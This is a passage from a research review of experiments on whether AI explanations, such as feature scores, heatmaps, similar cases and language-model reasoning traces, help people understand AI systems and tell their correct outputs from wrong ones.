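| Trained with unsigned scores, then tested without | 73.7% | 69.1% | 58.6% |
| Never saw explanations | 68.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

The apparent success of signed scores in the top row is weak evidence that anyone understood the classifier. The scores add up to the output, so showing them comes close to disclosing it. A participant could have compared the lengths of the bars without knowing what "alcohol" and "sulphates" meant. Hase and Bansal separated explained cases from test cases to rule out this kind of success.

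The forest results show that testing people only while they can see an explanation can be misleading. People correctly predicted the classifier's output 94.7% of the time when they could see signed scores, the best result of the three. Without the scores, they were right 56.6% of the time, slightly less often than people who had never seen an explanation. They could read the answer from the scores but had apparently learned nothing about the classifier that they could use afterwards.

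The results for income and wine are more encouraging. When they saw only the five values, people who had trained with signed scores did better than the untrained group by 11.3 points on income and 5.4 on wine. Those who had trained with unsigned scores did better by 5.3 points on income and 7.8 on wine. This is the right kind of evidence for tested understanding, because participants had to apply what they had learned to cases shown without explanations. Across all three subjects, the average gain was about five points for each kind of score.

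Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that trained participants had a significant overall advantage, though the pattern varied by subject. But when they tested each subject separately, only one of the six comparisons with the untrained group was statistically significant, the one for unsigned scores on wine. The study's assignment ratio implies that only about 48 people never saw explanations, or roughly 16 for each subject, so the tests could have missed sizeable benefits.

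The groups also differed in ways that may have favoured the explanations. In training, people with explanations predicted each case twice, before and after seeing the scores, so they had more practice. The researchers turned away 165 other people for failing comprehension questions, and the questions they cite are about how to read the explanations. If only the explained groups had to pass those, they would have lost more of their weaker members than the untrained group did. A lasting improvement is therefore plausible but uncertain for two of the three subjects. The tests followed soon after training, so they don't measure what a loan officer would remember a week later.

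Signed scores were much more useful than unsigned ones while people could see them, but had no consistent advantage after the scores were removed. On the wine task, people who had trained with unsigned scores did slightly better, although the difference was not significant. Perhaps working out which way a factor affects the prediction is tedious but helps people remember it. If so, a bank might give an officer signed scores when she needs to read one output quickly, but have her guess the signs first when she is learning to anticipate the classifier.

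### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". They had people rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then explain these things or answer questions about them. When people rated themselves again, their ratings consistently fell. The effect was stronger for things with complicated causes than for facts, procedures such as baking, or the plots of films. Later researchers also found it for political and social topics.

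People seem prone to this illusion partly because naming the parts of something feels like knowing how they work together. They also rarely have to explain how anything complicated works, so they seldom discover gaps in their knowledge. An AI explanation could easily encourage the same mistake. A loan officer who can list missed payments, debts and income as the factors behind a refusal may believe she knows how the classifier combines them.

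In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this with an imaginary lending platform. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven factors. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each factor shaded red or blue according to how much it raised or lowered the risk. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also call up new requests or invent their own. They then wrote down how the model worked, predicted its outputs in eight questions and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the factors and 7 meant also knowing how the factors interact.

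| Average rating of own understanding | 40 people with a moderator | 107 people online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing outputs without explanations | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings by a statistically significant 0.42 points. But these participants then answered an average of only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, where guessing would have given 1.86. Their final average rating was lower than before they saw any explanation. Writing an account of the model was enough to lower the ratings of the moderated group, who spent longer on it, but the online group's ratings hardly changed until they saw their results.

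Some participants turned single cases into general rules. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another factor, such as gender, also mattered. The display made this mistake easy because a shaded cell shows only what a fact contributed to one borrower's prediction, not how that contribution would change for another borrower.

The study is better evidence that people were overconfident than that explanations made them overconfident. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw an explanation, so most of the overconfidence was already there. The explanations may also have improved people's predictions, since no group took the test without seeing them. Anyone who scores 2.66 out of 8 on a test has good reason to lower their rating, whether or not they have seen explanations. The experiment does show that a researcher who stopped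 after the second rating would have recorded a success without learning how little people could predict.

People can also understand an algorithm better without feeling that they do. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2019 that showing people the workings of a university admissions algorithm improved their scores on a test of how it worked but did not make them feel that they understood it better. This result and the Amsterdam news experiment, in which explanations also improved test scores, are evidence against a strict version of the attitudes view, which holds that explanations produce only a feeling of understanding. But the result does not support measuring understanding by asking people whether they understand.

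### Explanations that are easy to read and easy to misread

A person can understand everything in an explanation and still draw a conclusion that it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for both. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations from a system that predicted the risk of chronic disease. Each person saw four kinds: a chart of feature importance scores, a map of how the output changes as two factors vary, a counterfactual, and the structure of the whole model. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false.

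The chart of feature importance scores, for example, might rank glucose first and body mass index second. Readers can tell from it that glucose is the most important factor, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the scores don't show the direction of a factor's effect. Many participants answered as though they could tell. With counterfactuals, people tended to assume that the factors mentioned were the most important ones, so the applicant in the loan example could wrongly conclude that his income mattered most.

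When a statement could be judged from the explanation, people were right 85% of the time with the two-factor map, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the whole model. They did worse when it couldn't. Even with the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer for four of the eight statements each person saw, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. With feature importance and the whole model, those who wrongly thought the explanation gave them the answer were significantly more confident than those who recognised that it didn't. The difference was not significant for the other two kinds of explanation.

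The data only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that explanations mislead more the easier they are to understand. People found the map and the feature importance chart easy to read but often misread them. They found the counterfactual harder to read and misread it less often. But they found the whole model hardest of all, and misread it about as often as the map and the chart, with no statistically significant difference. Each kind of explanation also came with different statements, some of which may have been more tempting than others. The people who best understood what the explanations stated did not misread them more than anyone else.

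The wording of the task probably contributed too. People who read that a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk of diabetes may have answered from general knowledge, and they would have been right about most real models. This habit is harmful mainly when a model has learned something strange, which is when an explanation is most needed. An officer who assumes that a high score for income means that higher incomes help would never discover that a classifier penalised them.

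Designers could reduce such misreadings by stating an explanation's limits beside it, as Xuan and colleagues recommend. A note might read, "These scores do not show whether a factor helped or hurt." Choosing the explanation that users find clearest is less reliable. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment with 288 people in which counterfactuals improved the accuracy of loan decisions, even though participants found them less understandable. The experiment did not measure how well participants understood the AI, so it shows only that an explanation can be useful without seeming clear.

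### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

The models in these experiments could give only simple outputs, such as one of two categories or a single number. A chatbot accepts any question and can answer in any words, so researchers use a version of counterfactual simulation instead. Suppose a bank's chatbot advises against a loan, saying that two missed payments in a year always rule an applicant out. A reader would expect it to advise against a loan for any other applicant with two missed payments in a year. The researcher then asks the chatbot about several such applicants. If it recommends a loan for one who earns £90,000, the explanation has misled the reader about what the chatbot does, even if the chatbot's advice was sound both times.

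An explanation can fail this test by creating wrong expectations or by creating none. For example, "I considered the applicant's whole situation" won't mislead anyone about the next applicant, because it gives no hint of what the chatbot will say about them. A fair test must therefore measure both how many other cases people can predict from an explanation and how often those predictions are correct.

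*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) summarises recent work of this kind. In 2024, Chen and colleagues (not the group whose theory appears above) applied the test to language models' explanations of their own answers. In 2025, Limpijankit and colleagues extended it to tasks in which a model writes longer text, and found that explanations helped prediction more when the task depended on skill than on knowledge. A likely reason is that a description of a skill carries over to new cases. For example, if a model explains a summary by pointing out that the main event comes first, readers learn that it may summarise the next article the same way. If it explains a correct answer about one medicine by stating a fact about that medicine, readers learn little about whether it will answer correctly about another.

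Having a second language model make the predictions costs far less than recruiting people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such a model can bypass the explanations. When asked to predict what the chatbot will say about an applicant, it can simply assess the applicant itself. If the two models learned from similar text, they will often agree, and the explanation will seem to have worked even though it made no difference. High scores from a language model are therefore poor evidence that a person would understand the chatbot any better.

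Human readers can take the same shortcut. If they know the right answer to a question, they can predict an accurate chatbot's answer without reading its explanation, just as a film fan could predict how an accurate classifier would label a review. This problem grows as models improve, because assuming the model will be right becomes a better way to predict it. Hase and Bansal's remedy of testing equal numbers of right and wrong outputs still works in principle, but researchers have to find enough questions that a strong model gets wrong. Until they run such tests with people, the best evidence on whether explanations improve tested understanding will come from small classifiers of wines, incomes and film reviews. Researchers know even less about how well people can predict a model from its reasoning traces, which readers can misinterpret in other ways.

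## Do explanations help people tell correct outputs from wrong ones?

A loan officer using a classifier has to decide whether to act on its output. She seldom has to predict that output, because it is already on her screen. If explanations work by following human reasoning, a good one should help her decide, since she can compare the classifier's reasons with her own. If they mainly change attitudes, she should accept more outputs, both correct and wrong. Fok and Weld would expect her to catch more mistakes only when the explanation shows her something she can check. A study can distinguish these possibilities by counting accepted correct outputs and accepted wrong ones separately, and by showing some participants the AI's output with no explanation.

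### When the AI is no better than its users

By 2020, several papers had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight of them and points out that in each, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't recognise any of its errors.

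Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions like those on US law school admission tests. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on law. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. On the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by always following the AI.

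Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some saw nothing else. Others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer or, for the law questions, a short written argument for it. Some saw explanations supporting each of the two most likely answers, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low.

People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't measurably improve their performance further. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the answer. On the other two tasks, the differences between help with and without explanations were also well within chance. Highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand did no better than the AI's own, so the lack of improvement was probably not due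 to poor explanations.

That flat average combines two opposite changes. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, for beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so a one-point rise in acceptance of correct outputs offsets a rise of about five points in acceptance of wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, can therefore fall quite a lot while accuracy stays the same.

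Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people working alone got right, and participants on this task most often reported ignoring the AI. They also learned the right answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became wary after seeing a few obvious mistakes, and that this wariness outweighed the persuasive effect of the explanations. If so, how obvious an AI's mistakes are may matter more than how it explains its answers.

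Participants who saw explanations were more likely to find the AI's assistance useful, but they were not measurably more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked explanations, with a counterargument when confidence was low, said the assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The gaps on the other two tasks were 16 and 18 percentage points.

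### The comparison with a bare prediction

To measure what an explanation contributes, an experiment has to include people who see the AI's prediction without an explanation, not just people who have no AI. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) assigned 300 online workers to decide either whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone had a high income. On each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule that was enough to determine that prediction. A rule might state that the model predicts reoffending for anyone under 25 with several earlier offences. Each person judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

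On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people who saw its predictions did significantly better than people without an AI, whether or not they also saw explanations. The groups with and without explanations did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the AI was right about 69% of the time and people alone about 64%, and no group did significantly better than any other. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only predictions, they could have credited the explanations with the whole improvement on the income task.

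People in both AI groups followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. They did this better on the income task. Explanations had no detectable effect on how often people followed the AI, or on how much more often they followed correct predictions than wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations made people accept the AI's answers more often.

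This null result is informative only about fairly large effects, although Alufaisan and colleagues argue that the sample was large enough to make it meaningful. With 50 people in a group and scores as spread out as those in the reoffending task, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of five or six percentage points on one task, but would probably have missed a difference of two. Only 10 of the 100 people who saw predictions without explanations beat the AI they worked with, as did 4 of the 100 who saw explanations.

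### Tests that favour different explanations

Researchers often choose between explanations by asking people which they prefer, or by testing how well people can predict the AI. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, checked whether either method identifies the explanation that leads to better decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of plates it considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

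In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
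| Making the decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Making the decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test found no difference in accuracy between the two explanations, though its trust ratings favoured the similar plates. People making real decisions rated the list of ingredients higher but caught many more mistakes with the similar plates, so choosing an explanation by their ratings would have let more errors through. Because the question had only two answers, the table also gives acceptance rates. With similar plates, people accepted 78% of correct outputs and 37% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.41. With the list, they accepted 81% and 52%, a discrimination of 0.29.

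In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone who sees four plates of fries next to a photograph of churros can easily spot the mistake. An ingredient list takes more work because the reader has to match each word to something in the picture. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found this too much effort and deferred to the AI, and perhaps thought it more competent because its explanation demanded more thought. In the prediction experiment, people had to study the explanations to do the task, which could be why its results did not carry over.

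The experiment also produced a result in favour of explanations. People who saw either kind of explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 46% for those who had no AI. The six-point gain is uncertain because only 19 people saw the AI's answer alone, and the significance test appears to treat the 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with the same main results. Even so, a participant who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%, slightly more than the people who saw explanations.

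### What people bring to an explanation

Similar cases might help because of how they look on the screen, or because they fit better with what people already know. To investigate this, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. (This is a third group led by a Chen, not the one behind the theory of task and model boundaries.) Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half chose one of five professions for the author of an online biography.

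Each person first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's answer. Half of these cases came with signed feature scores, shown as a bar chart or as coloured words. The other half came with the two most similar people from the AI's training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers picked the cases so that the AI was wrong on 6 of the 16.

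Participants drew on three kinds of intuition when they overruled the AI. The simplest was a strong hunch about the answer. One participant who knew something about trucking believed that truck drivers earned well, and ignored the AI's prediction that a particular driver did not. The second was about which features mattered. Participants objected, for example, when a chart gave age too little weight compared with education, or when highlights marked the word "university" but not "adjunct". The third was about when AI is unreliable. Some participants discounted predictions that relied on gender, and became suspicious when the AI had been wrong about similar people.

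Feature scores often got in the way of the first sort. Coloured words drew people's attention before they had read the biography, and one participant complained that the highlights made them think less. In eight income cases, people had been right on their own but then switched to the AI's wrong answer. In five of these, the participant admitted to having only a weak hunch and deferred to the AI. There were ten such cases with biographies, and in four of them the participant disagreed with the explanation but accepted the AI's answer anyway. When the explanation showed similar people instead, participants could look at the case first and then choose whether to use the explanation.

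The published counts show how often people ended up with the right answer.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, no AI | 95 of 130 (73%) | 32 of 78 (41%) |
| Income, feature scores | 56 of 65 (86%) | 7 of 39 (18%) |
| Income, similar people | 59 of 65 (91%) | 15 of 39 (38%) |
| Biographies, no AI | 88 of 130 (68%) | 37 of 78 (47%) |
| Biographies, feature scores | 58 of 65 (89%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
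| Biographies, similar people | 55 of 65 (85%) | 19 of 39 (49%) |

With feature scores, people became more accurate on the cases the AI got right and less accurate, by about as much, on the cases it got wrong. With examples of similar people, they kept most of the gain and made few extra mistakes. Their overall accuracy with these examples was 71% on both tasks, higher than the 60% or 61% they achieved alone and the AI's 62.5%. Some of the difference in how many of the AI's mistakes people caught may be luck. The cases shown with similar people were no easier overall than those shown with feature scores, but the ones the AI got wrong were easier. Participants had already been right alone on 38 of those 78 cases, compared with 31 of the 78 that the AI got wrong with feature scores.

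Much of the rest seems to depend on whether the AI had also been wrong about the similar examples people saw. In 23 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong and people saw similar examples, it had been wrong about both examples. That never happened in the 130 cases where it was right. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 cases. They had been wrong on their own in 8 of the 23, and corrected themselves in 7 of those 8. When the AI had been right about at least one example, people caught only 14 of its 55 mistakes.

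This fits the theory of task and model boundaries, because the similar cases, unlike the feature scores, came with true answers, which gave readers some information about where the model goes wrong. But a designer can't count on such a clear warning. It was missing for most of the errors even here, and a more accurate model would rarely be wrong about both neighbours. Other kinds of example may not help at all. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found that examples did less than feature scores to help people rely on the model appropriately.

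The study is small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and 42% considered themselves experts. Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether feature scores did more harm than a bare prediction would have. Thinking aloud may also have changed the results. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while making the fat-content decisions, the participants' preferences resembled those from the prediction experiment, probably because talking about the explanations forced them to pay attention. Ordinary users don't think aloud and may only glance at the examples, so they could benefit less.

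### What the pooled results can settle

The most direct pooled evidence comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues. According to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that explanations had no additional effect over the AI's predictions alone.

Two later syntheses are larger but address the question less directly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. Both report Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

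| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Experiments with explanations, compared with those without | No significant difference | Larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.002) |

In the 2024 synthesis, people usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give them less attention. The result does not fully support that advice, because the analysis compares experiments that differ in task, participants and much else, and it puts heatmaps, rules and examples of similar cases in a single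 category. If some explanations help and others harm, their average effect could easily be close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. The analysis also measures overall performance, which might not reflect a change in people's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

The 2026 result is weak evidence against the earlier one, which it seems to contradict. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as exploratory. Experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways that helped people. Explanations could also produce a larger gain over the person alone simply by making people follow a good AI more often. Language-model agents found the papers, extracted the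 figures and coded whether each experiment offered an explanation. A second model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but Vaccaro and colleagues say that larger independent checks are needed, including of how the agents coded features such as explanations.

In the 2024 synthesis, when people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). In one set of experiments that shared a design, people identifying birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again scored 73% and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves.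 On this account, people who can barely do the task will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

### Factories, hospitals and shops

If knowledge matters this much, results from crowd workers may understate how much explanations can help professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested professionals on tasks from their own jobs. Factory workers made 9,600 judgements about whether electronic products were defective, and radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI's assessment, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

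Compared with an AI without explanations, heatmaps improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). These sizeable gains come from preregistered experiments that used realistic images and people who do this kind of work. They are the best evidence against the claim that explanations never improve decisions. The gains could come partly from people following the AI's correct assessments more often, as in other experiments. But a heatmap on a product photograph also lets the worker check the AI's assessment directly. If the AI reports a defect and colours one corner of a circuit board, the worker can look at that corner and see whether anything is wrong.

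*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found that heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a biased AI model's errors. The researchers gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, while others saw predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

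| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have helped modestly, but even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI. The biased model's heatmaps marked parts of the X-ray with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have made these trained clinicians suspicious.

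Both studies used heatmaps, so the form of explanation can't explain why their results differed. One likely reason is that a heatmap makes the answer easier to check on a circuit board than on an X-ray. An inspector can look at the highlighted patch of a board and see whether it contains a defect. If the heatmap highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, the clinician learns that the model had a bad reason, but the patient may still have pneumonia, and the clinician has to work out the diagnosis unaided. Another likely reason is skill at reading the image. Radiologists interpret X-rays all day, while the clinicians in the second study were mostly general hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The models' errors also differed, since Jabbour and colleagues built theirs to be wrong in a systematic way that few clinicians would have met before. No experiment has varied these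 factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Explanations can also make people accept fewer of a model's recommendations. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-Making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) describe a field experiment at a large fashion company. Employees deciding how many items of each product to send to each shop received recommendations either from a simple model they could understand or from an opaque one that performed about as well. When they felt very uncertain about demand, employees accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and made better decisions with them.

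Employees who could follow the simple model thought they could see where it had gone wrong, and changed its recommendations based on their own stories about why a product would or wouldn't sell. Employees with the opaque model couldn't do this, and trusted it because colleagues like themselves had helped to develop and test it. Employees were less persuaded by the model they could understand, which counts against the idea that explanations always persuade. The result also doesn't support the idea that understanding leads to good corrections. Nobody can check a sales forecast on the day the stock goes out, so employees could use their knowledge to form an opinion about a recommendation, but not to tell whether it was right. Comparing two models also provides weaker evidence than comparing the same model with and without an explanation, because two models that perform equally well overall can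 still make different mistakes.

Where explanations succeeded, they showed people the object itself or a known outcome. Factory workers could look at the marked spot, Buçinca and colleagues' participants could see that the AI's similar plates did not match the meal, and Chen and colleagues' participants could see true answers for similar people. Word highlights, feature scores and rules mostly describe the model, so readers have to use their own knowledge to judge whether the output is correct. People who know a lot about the subject can sometimes do this, but expertise did not help clinicians and stock planners when the right answer was not available to them.

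### Following a mostly accurate AI more often

Accuracy can rise even when an explanation gives the reader nothing new to check, as the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows. Its results for explanations in ordinary language appeared earlier in this report. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, which served as the advice. Others also saw the two separate assessments, and half of each group saw explanations too. Each person judged 16 cars, and the advice was right on 12 of them.

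| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference, in points | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The share of right decisions, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% in the first group to 66.9% in the last. The gap between how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice hardly changed. The first group followed the advice on 65% of cars and the last group on 74%. If people had followed the advice at those rates without being able to tell correct advice from wrong, the share of right decisions would still have risen by about 4.6 points, nearly all of the 5.1-point improvement. The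 rise in acceptance of wrong advice was not statistically significant on its own, because each person saw only four wrong answers.

Following the AI's advice more often was sensible in this experiment. Participants overruled correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice, and someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time. Following more often might not be sensible with a less accurate AI, because the last group's habits would produce more correct answers than the first group's only if the AI were right more than about 47% of the time.

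Showing participants separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications affected their decisions mainly when the two assessments agreed. In those cases, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also cut the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice. Both assessments also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake in both. When the assessments disagreed, people overruled wrong advice 46.2% of the time without seeing them and 46.7% of the time when they saw them. Showing the disagreement therefore made almost no difference, even though it gave people a reason to look harder at the car.

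## Do readable reasoning texts from language models help people judge answers?

A language model can generate a fluent argument for almost any answer. The argument might help people judge the answer by setting out steps to follow, or it might make a wrong answer sound right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with general knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

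Fok and Weld's view fits this result. A reader can open a source or notice that an explanation gives two different lengths for the same river, but a smooth paragraph without sources or contradictions gives her nothing to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanations, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Length may therefore discourage checking, both by raising readers' confidence and by making the text more work to check.

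These explanations were ordinary chatbot text. A reasoning trace might help people judge answers better, because it contains the steps leading to the answer and may show where an error occurred.

### Exam problems that readers couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested traces on people who knew the subject but could rarely check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that shows its full trace. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and was paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

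The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer, and the second also saw R1's full trace. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is close to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The fourth read a one-sided explanation from a second model, which was told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth read the same model's arguments for and against the answer.

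One problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1's answer was correct. In the trace, R1 applies a shortcut for symmetric functions, proves that the shortcut is valid, and then works through the calculation. The summary gives the shortcut and the result in a few lines. The argument against the answer lists possible mistakes, such as a sign error, but doesn't identify any in R1's solution.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points |
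|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided text helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people could tell them apart just as well with the full trace. Compared with the answer alone, the full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers argue that only the two-sided text both raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but the summary did both too.

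The paper also claims that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its results, that share was highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3%) and lower with every kind of text (40.9% to 43.9%).

People who saw the full trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% for those who saw the two-sided text. If the rates in the table held for other models, the full trace would lead to more correct judgements whenever the model was right more than about half the time. With a model that is right nine times in ten, the two-sided text would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The difference in harm could be that large for a drug dose, but probably not for a crossword clue.

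All these comparisons are imprecise. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so each discrimination score has a margin of error of roughly 13 or 14 points. The margin for a difference between two groups is nearly 20 points, more than the 14.6 points separating the two-sided text from the answer alone. Chance could explain the gap even when all four kinds of text are pooled, which gives a discrimination score of 18 points against 6 for the answer alone. The margins are rough estimates because they treat the judgements as independent, although each person made eight.

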